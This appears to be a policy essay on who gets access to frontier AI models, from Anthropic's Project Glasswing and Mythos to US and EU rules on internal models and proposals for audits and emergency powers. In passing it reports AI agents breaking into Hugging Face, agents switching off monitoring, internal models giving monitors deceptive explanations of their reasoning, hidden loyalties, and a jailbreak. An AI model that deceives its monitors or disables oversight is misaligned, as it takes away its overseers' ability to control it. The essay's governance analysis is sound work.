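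Biology is close to the opposite case. A model that could help design a dangerous virus might also help design a vaccine, but testing and producing the vaccine would take months at best, and billions of people would then have to get it. A short head start for vaccine makers would not remove the danger, which is a reason to restrict this ability for much longer.

Cybersecurity falls in between, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws and a defender who fixes one removes it for good. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a program whose makers can fix 100 a month. If they get the model two months before attackers do, 800 flaws remain when the attacks begin. With a ten-month head start, they could fix them all. They could also do it in two months by fixing 500 a month, so adding engineers can help as much as a longer head start.

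It is harder to decide whether to share models that are skilled at AI research. Releasing one weakens the leader's compounding advantage, but it also speeds up every other developer, including careless ones.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented attempt to give defenders a head start. Participants could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, while the public could not use it. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

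Anthropic chose the participants. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 800 billion output tokens at the Preview's price.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

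Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 of the browser's security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026 (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*). Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of these, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. The security expert Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

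Some of Mozilla's progress came from models that anyone could buy. It had already built a system around Claude Opus 4.6 that searched many files at once and made the model demonstrate each bug with a working test. Its fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, before the jump in April. Mozilla also had more than 100 people contributing code to the effort, which few software projects could match. A single high-severity bug is not necessarily enough to compromise Firefox, since an attacker usually has to combine several to get through its layers of protection.

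Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that software defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. If he is right, defenders need only one good head start for each program. But Opus 4.6 had led to just 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, two versions before the Mythos fixes, so a model stronger than Mythos might well find flaws that Mythos missed. Programmers also keep adding new code. Defenders may therefore need a head start with every new generation of models, and somebody would have to decide each time who gets it.

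Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies rely on, and they had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 62% as serious. If that rate holds for the rest, there were nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about 2% of the likely total. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes.

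These figures are early, since the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, and Anthropic says it probably missed some fixes that maintainers made quietly. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 18 days later, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had also beaten AISI's trend in cyber ability, was already on sale. Glasswing gave large companies with paid security teams a useful head start. That head start was probably too short for open-source software, because finding flaws had become so much faster than fixing them.

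### Who was left out?

European authorities complained first. In April POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic. Even the German agency could not test the model, although Britain's AISI already had. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. It also reports that Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, objected to private control of models with such far-reaching effects.

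Banks complained that several large American banks could test their systems with Mythos before European ones could. Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. Anthropic was by then preparing to give access to European and British banks.

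At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. Officials cited security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The second concern means the government is competing for access as well as protecting public safety. Five weeks later, Anthropic more than doubled the planned expansion, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others.

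On 12 June, the US government barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official told Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to the Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. Two weeks later, the government let some US companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). European defenders' access had depended first on Anthropic's decisions and then on a foreign government's.

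Glasswing can be seen as a sound way to let defenders prepare and also as a private company deciding who may protect themselves. The software developer Simon Willison took the first view on the day of the announcement, writing in the title of a post that restricting Mythos to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". Anthropic selected organisations by how many people an attack could harm, which is a sensible test, and there is no good evidence that it excluded anyone to punish a critic or hurt a competitor. Google, which sells rival models, was a launch partner. But the test favours large organisations, and those that failed it had no independent body to appeal to.

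Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, or at most one for every thousand that might need it. This gap seems a more serious objection to Glasswing than the choice of any particular partner.

### Four ways to share a model

A developer can share a model by publishing the weights, selling access with safeguards, admitting vetted users, or giving access to institutions whose job is to check the powerful. It can also combine these approaches.

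| Option | Risk of misuse | Effect on concentration of power | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Highest, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model | Reduces dependence on the developer, but running many copies still takes a lot of compute | Technically easy, but costs the developer much of its income from selling access |
| Public release with safeguards | Moderate, and depends on how well the filters work | Shares ordinary abilities widely, but the developer can block some or cut users off | Already common, though the filters also block legitimate work |
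| Access for vetted users | Low for a small group, but rises as the group grows | Favours those admitted and gives power to whoever admits them | Practical for hundreds of organisations, much harder for hundreds of thousands |
| Access for several independent bodies | Low, because there are few users | Strengthens checks on companies and governments, but leaves the public behind | Largely untested, and needs guarantees that the developer can't withdraw |

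Open weights protect users against the developer but also expose the public to criminals. The freedom that let Perplexity remove the Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1 also lets a criminal remove a model's refusal to write malicious code. Anthropic, which competes with open models, stressed the danger in its May essay on China. It cited a US government test in which another version of R1, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That result shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that openness made them weak. Anthropic is still right that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights.

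Refusing to publish weights mostly delays the spread of a model's abilities. Open models are only months behind closed ones on separate cyber tasks, so as long as other developers keep publishing, an ability that one company withholds will probably be in open models within a year. That delay may be long enough to fix a browser's security flaws, but would do little to protect people from a new biological virus.

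Selling access with safeguards lets a developer share most of a model's abilities while filtering the dangerous ones. But the jailbreak behind the June order shows why filtering is hard in cybersecurity. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is also what a defender would ask. The company replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no method that broadly unlocked the model's cyber abilities. It also suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

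If attackers and defenders make the same requests, the developer has to vet users to tell them apart. But vetted access isn't secure. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Each organisation given access is also another place where a leak can start. If each independently had a 0.2% chance of letting an intruder in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 50 organisations and 33% with 200. With 100,000, a leak would be practically certain, and the scheme would in effect be a public release.

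Sharing models with courts, legislatures, auditors and rival firms is the option most relevant to concentrated power. These institutions need a model good enough to examine what a company or government is doing, even if the public can't use it. An auditor could search an internal model for hidden loyalties with tools as good as the developer's. A legislature could get advice as good as the president's before voting on military robots, and a court could examine technical evidence without relying on the company it was judging.

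AISI's tests of Mythos are a limited precedent, since AISI is a government body and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. A legislature that relied on a single company's model would struggle to oversee that company, because the model's answers might favour it. It would do better to use models from several suppliers and compare their answers. Rival firms have the skill to find faults in one another's models, but they could also copy what they tested, so developers would probably let them work only under strict supervision. If a developer or a government can switch off a court's access to a model, the court could lose that access during a dispute, when it needs the model.

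For cybersecurity, the evidence from Glasswing favours a short period of vetted access followed by a filtered public release, and far more money for fixing open-source software. Dangerous biological abilities justify longer restrictions. Neither restriction justifies excluding auditors and legislatures, since admitting a few dozen more institutions would add little to the risk of misuse.

### One project or several?

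Governments could also change who builds the strongest models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together. The partnership would start with a pilot, expand as it succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single countries.

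A joint project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. A company that delays a model for safety tests risks losing customers to one that doesn't, whereas a single project would have no domestic rival. A joint project would also be easier to guard. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. If three projects each have a 10% chance per year of having their weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single project with the same security would have a 10% chance, though thieves would try harder to steal from it.

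Competition helps when the danger is secrecy and abuse because rivals can check one another's models, as Davidson argued. If each independent rival had a 40% chance of exposing a hidden loyalty in a model, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of two rivals would expose it (1 − 0.6²). In a single project, only insiders and official auditors could do so. Competing companies also keep prices down and give customers alternatives, and their different methods make it less likely that every important model has the same fault.

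Belfield would enforce the arrangement through chips. Because so few companies can make advanced chips, governments could refuse them to any developer that didn't comply. This makes the proposal more realistic, but it also makes the project harder to restrain, because nobody who distrusted it could leave and build an alternative. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on huge amounts of compute. He acknowledges that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms made strong models cheap to train.

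Having several companies in one country is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the government can give them all the same order. An allied project could restrain an American president better than three American companies can, but only if the other governments had votes and working copies of the models on their own territory. If all the copies stayed in the United States, an order like the one in June 2026 could shut the allies out of a project they had paid for.

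A joint Western project would also not end the race with China, and might intensify it by looking like preparation for conflict. Without firm guarantees about who controls the models, it seems safer to have several competing developers under common safety rules. A merger would be much harder to reverse than a set of rules. It would make more sense if companies could not protect their model weights at all, or if competition made them ignore clear warnings.

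### Would slowing down help?

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for some restraint in autumn 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate on it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

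Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the logarithm instead. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a fixed sample of its own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know which ones.

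One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it before anyone finds a use for the model. But companies train on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and post-training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured beforehand. A company with plenty of compute could stay below the limit and still pull ahead through better post-training or by running more agents. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

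The effect on concentration depends on what the companies agree to limit. A fixed ceiling on capability would narrow the gap, because the leader would have to stop there while followers kept improving. If a follower is 5 ECI points behind and gains 15 points a year, it catches up in four months. Chinese developers, about seven months behind on average, could catch up within a year if they kept their pace. If they hadn't joined the agreement, they could then pass the ceiling and take the lead, so a ceiling that covers only American companies would be unlikely to last.

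If a speed limit instead slows every company from 15 points a year to 7.5, a 5-point gap stays at 5 points, but the follower needs eight months to cover it rather than four. Society is then less likely to be unprepared for each model, and the leader stays ahead for longer.

Either limit could also protect today's leading developers from newcomers. While it lasted, the leaders would keep their customers, staff and chip contracts, and a start-up could not attract investors by promising a model much better than theirs. Compute already on order would keep arriving, so the richest developers could train much larger models as soon as the limit ended. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. If he is right, the companies with the most money would be best placed when development resumed. The leaders would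 also have a strong say in what counted as adequate monitoring, and could set a standard that only they could afford to meet.

Both proposals come from companies that might benefit in this way, but they would also give up revenue, so their warnings may still be sincere. An agreement would be less likely to entrench these companies if outsiders set the safety standard, small developers far below the limit were exempt from the agreement's costs, and any company that met the standard could proceed.

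A pause that applied only to releases would be the worst kind of pause for concentration of power. If companies kept improving their models by 15 points a year but released nothing for six months, their internal models would move another 7.5 points ahead of what the public could use. The public wouldn't necessarily be safer, either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and Yeni Şafak's account of the same report describes internal systems that give human monitors deceptive explanations of their reasoning. Staff can misuse an unreleased model, thieves can steal it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no customer involved.

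OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits and suggested that developers agree on how to evaluate frontier models, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time the models are first used. He linked this to the voluntary safety accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*. Outsiders could challenge a model's safety case before it helps build its successor if "first used" includes use by a company's own staff, but the challenge could come months too late if the phrase means use by customers.

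## What do laws and company rules require of internal models, and what has been proposed?

Whether a company's own staff count as users matters for existing laws as well as for Altman's proposal. California, New York and the European Union all have rules that partly cover internal models, but legislators wrote them mainly to address accidents, weapons and runaway AI. None requires a developer to assess whether its models could concentrate power.

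### When release is the trigger

Most product laws apply once a company sells something, which works for products like toasters that can't hurt the public while they are still in the factory. But an AI model can do harm before it has any customers, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

If a law required a safety report on the day of release, a company that never released its model would never file one. A company that used a model internally for nine months before releasing it would file only after those nine months, during which the model could have helped to build several successors. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

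Releasing a model also produces evidence about it. Kwon and Casper point out that customers, researchers, journalists and competitors examine a model that is on sale, whereas regulators learn about an internal one only if the company tells them. Regulators have more access in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see live monitoring data, and drug companies must send regulators their trial plans before testing begins.

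### The laws in California, New York and the EU

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Covers internal use? | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, for the largest developers | Probably, but the key boundaries are untested |
| Who receives the information? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
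| Concentration of power counts as a risk? | No | No | Only as an example that companies may consider |
| Who enforces it? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so a model that stays inside the company does not require one. The legislature therefore added separate duties for internal use, which apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

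These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they review risks before they release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and how they protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders. Every three months they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, although a company can set "another reasonable schedule".

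The public can't request these summaries, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. The statute lets officials send incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, but that clause does not mention the summaries about internal use.

New York's legislature copied most of these provisions for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text is stricter than California's law in places. The new office must agree to any schedule for the summaries other than a quarterly one, and may share them with other public bodies. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

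They must also register and name every owner with a stake of at least 5%, or at least 50% if the company is publicly traded. This is the closest either state comes to requiring developers to disclose who controls them. The rule will reveal little about who owns publicly traded companies, though securities filings normally name their large shareholders.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

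That last condition excludes from the clause much of what a powerful person might do with an internal model. An executive who used one to break into a competitor's network would be supervising it, so the attack would not count, however much damage it did, though ordinary criminal law would still apply. A model with a hidden loyalty might count as evading its user's control, but only if it could cause death or damage on the required scale, so a bloodless takeover might not qualify.

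The state laws constrain governments even less. Both definitions exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", and SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's federal contract. The drafters probably wanted to avoid interfering with national security. But the laws offer little protection against a head of state who uses a company's models, which is one of the likelier sources of danger.

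The fines are also small. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban may deter companies more than the fines do, because a company that had lied to a regulator would have trouble keeping its investors' trust.

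The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying them "for own use". Kwon and Casper read this as covering internal deployment. The Act exempts research done before a system is put into service, and systems built "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption covers a model that speeds up the development of a company's commercial products.

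The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places one on the market. Under Recital 97, a model that its developer builds into its own system and puts into service "should be considered to be placed on the market". The recital exempts purely internal processes that don't affect customers or people's rights, but models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them. An American company that ran a model only in the United States could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

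The Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with these rules. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the companies' detailed reports to the AI Office must describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper point out that companies have to submit these reports only when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

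The Code is the only one of these texts that mentions concentration of power, which an appendix lists among examples of risks that a company may consider. The four risks that companies must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore decide that concentrated power was not a systemic risk of its model and still comply fully with the Code.

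### What regulators still can't see

Neither state defined "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, or how much the company relies on its output. A company could let 30 researchers use a new model for two months and still call that testing.

Models also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then in February trains it on the company's code and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report. California and New York let developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The EU Code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but the company decides whether they have.

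Officials also can't ask for information about a model if they don't know that it exists. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and weights. The bill would bar developers that don't comply from releasing a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company that never released its model could therefore ignore the law for years unless an employee reported it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on AI legislation of theirs in September 2026.

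New York's register solves part of this problem because officials can use it to see which developers to ask, but it won't list those developers' internal models. The events of 2026 fit Kwon and Casper's account fairly well. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's Model 2 because the company chose to disclose it, and of OpenAI's unnamed model because the model took part in a break-in.

Better reporting under these laws would still reveal little about concentrated power, because the reports cover what a model might do, not what its owners tell it to do. An honest summary could reassure a regulator about a model even while the chief executive was using it to spy on the company's critics.

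### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. He also said he would name someone to oversee it. That person might pressure the companies, but would be poorly placed to object if the president misused their models.

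In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and examine its models and practices. The closest example so far is METR's 11-week stay at Anthropic, after which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

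A company that broke such a promise might face a claim that it misled investors, but no regulator could make it restore the evaluators' access. Evaluators who measure the speed of research or test a model for dangerous abilities also might not see what senior staff ask the model to do.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made written commitments about concentrated power. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The charter does not define "unduly", so the company's board would have to interpret it. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. That would reduce the pressure to take risks, but it would remove a rival that could have limited that project's power.

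The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI could try to hold the company to the charter, and so could the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the foundation. An outsider harmed by a breach would probably have no legal claim.

Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning resembles Forethought's argument that a model that refuses could take the place of the soldier or official who would once have refused.

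A trained refusal is a better safeguard than a statement of values because nobody has to enforce it. But it is only as reliable as the training, and the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, not every specialised one. A leader with access to a helpful-only version would face no refusal, and only Anthropic could stop them.

### Proposals to disclose more

Most proposals aim to preserve checks on whoever holds the strongest models. Disclosure comes first, because nobody can check a model they don't know about.

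Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for developers to answer about their internal models. To answer the two that bear directly on power, a company would state roughly how many employees can use each model and how senior they are, and which uses it prohibits. It would also report how its internal models compare with its public ones, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of the computing power for internal AI use goes to them. It would publish benchmark scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

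The public would get general summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could still do harm. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. The proposal also relies on companies to answer honestly, and a regulator who learned that 12 executives have unrestricted access would still not know what they do with it.

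Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common reporting standard. Companies would report how far AI has taken over each kind of research task. They would flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because a company-wide average might not show it. They would also report how much compute agents can use on experiments without approval, and which decisions the company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a new model internally.

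In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended making similar reporting on automation mandatory. Such reporting would warn outsiders earlier that a company's lead was about to grow. Reserving decisions for people does much less to limit concentrated power, because one chief executive could still make all of them.

Legislators would also need a better trigger for legal duties than a model's release. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when an organisation relies on a model for important work, or when it runs a model with reduced safeguards. These triggers target the right models, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of how it uses them. Alternatively, duties could begin once a company had used a set amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that handles a lot of routine work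 and miss a dangerous one that a few people use sparingly.

### Limiting what one leader can order

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought proposed explicit rules against using AI to seize power. Developers would write them into the specifications that shape a model's behaviour and into their terms of service and government contracts. Governments would adopt similar rules for their own AI systems, so that military robots would follow the law over orders from the head of state. In 2025 Stix and colleagues proposed that each company decide which staff may use an internal model and for what purposes, with a technical team to apply the policy and a board to oversee it.

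Such a policy could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. If each of three approvers had a 20% chance of agreeing to an improper request and decided independently, the chance of all three agreeing would be 0.8%. It would be much higher if the person making the request could dismiss the approvers.

The main weakness of rules inside a company is that whoever runs it can usually change the policy, replace the board or order staff to train a model that doesn't refuse illegitimate orders. A legal requirement would be harder to undo, but legislators would have to define which orders are illegitimate. They could start with easy cases, for example by banning the training of any model to conceal whom it serves.

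### Logs and audits

A rule about instructions is of little use unless someone can find out what instructions were given. Forethought recommended that developers have their models audited for hidden loyalties. A complete record of who gave a model which instructions would also help an auditor or a court investigate the model's owners.

Keeping such a record is difficult. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and Anthropic has acknowledged "simple ways to disable monitoring". Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. If agents and an outside tester can get around the monitoring, a senior employee probably can too. Sending a copy of the logs straight to an outside body would make them more secure, but that body would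 then hold many trade secrets.

People also have to notice what the logs contain. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens. Companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people work more carefully when they suspect a test.

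Companies would also report how long they take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If a larger incident produced 5,000 flags and staff reviewed 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, the review would take 100 weeks. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but agents can do a lot of damage in a day.

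Even a person who reviews a decision may approve whatever the AI recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent secretly promoted one option to its users, who chose it 86% of the time. They propose planting flawed recommendations as well, and reporting how often people reject them. These tests could also show whether staff would question an improper order that came through an AI system.

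The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would give outside audits a legal basis. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, says the organisations would compete and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. California passed its own law on independent verification in September.

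Competition could improve the audits, but if companies choose their own auditors, it could also reward lenient ones. Revoking an auditor's licence would correct this only after something has gone wrong. The bill's standard is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have no clear duty to look for abuse by the company's own leaders.

Some newer proposals still tie checks to a model's release. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed continuous testing by government and independent experts, along with independent audits of a developer's safeguards before it releases a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Unless the continuous testing also covered internal models, a company could avoid these outside checks by releasing nothing.

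### Protecting whistleblowers

Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only reliable source of information about what happens inside a company. SB 53 protects staff who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each employee who uses it, and share each report with their directors, except any director accused in it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

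These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer told to build a hidden loyalty into a model might not qualify, and would also have to connect that loyalty to the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Other California laws protect employees who report crimes, but much of what would concentrate power is not obviously a crime. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections in late amendments. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

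It would take little effort to extend the protection to all employees and contractors, and to reports of secret instructions or hidden loyalties. This would help most in the next few years, while people still do enough of the work to notice such problems.

### Sharing access by law

Forethought also proposed giving several independent bodies access to the strongest models. Government evaluators now get such access only by agreement with developers. A legislature could give auditors, courts and its own staff a legal right to use models as capable as those the developer uses itself. The law might also have to require working copies on computers that neither the developer nor the president controls, so that neither could cut off access in a dispute, though thieves could target those copies too.

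### Emergency powers

Some bills would let the government stop a dangerous model, even one that a company uses only internally, which could interrupt the research loop before an advantage compounds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company refused. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order shutdowns in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

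A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would cover development as well as deployment, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model internal. A summary of the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI capable of dominating humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This definition covers a takeover by AI more clearly than a takeover by people using AI.

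The other part of the definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Officials could argue for years about whether that includes a model that proves theorems but can't reliably run a business. An American ban also wouldn't bind developers abroad. MeriTalk reported that senators left for the recess before the November elections without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

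The case for emergency powers is strong when a model is attacking other companies' networks and its developer can't or won't stop it. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is close. However, officials who can act earlier, on weaker evidence, also have more freedom to act for the wrong reasons.

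The president appoints and can dismiss the officials who would hold these powers. An administration could suspend a company that criticised it, or threaten to, and leave a friendlier competitor alone. The Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would also hold the FRONTIER Act's powers. There is no good evidence that the government issued that order to punish Anthropic, but it gave so few reasons that outsiders would have struggled to tell if it had.

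Congress could make these powers harder to abuse. It could make an order expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it, and require officials to give their evidence to the court and to both parties' leaders in Congress. The order should also apply to the government's own copies of the model. Otherwise, an order that shut the model down for everyone else would leave the government as the only institution able to use it.
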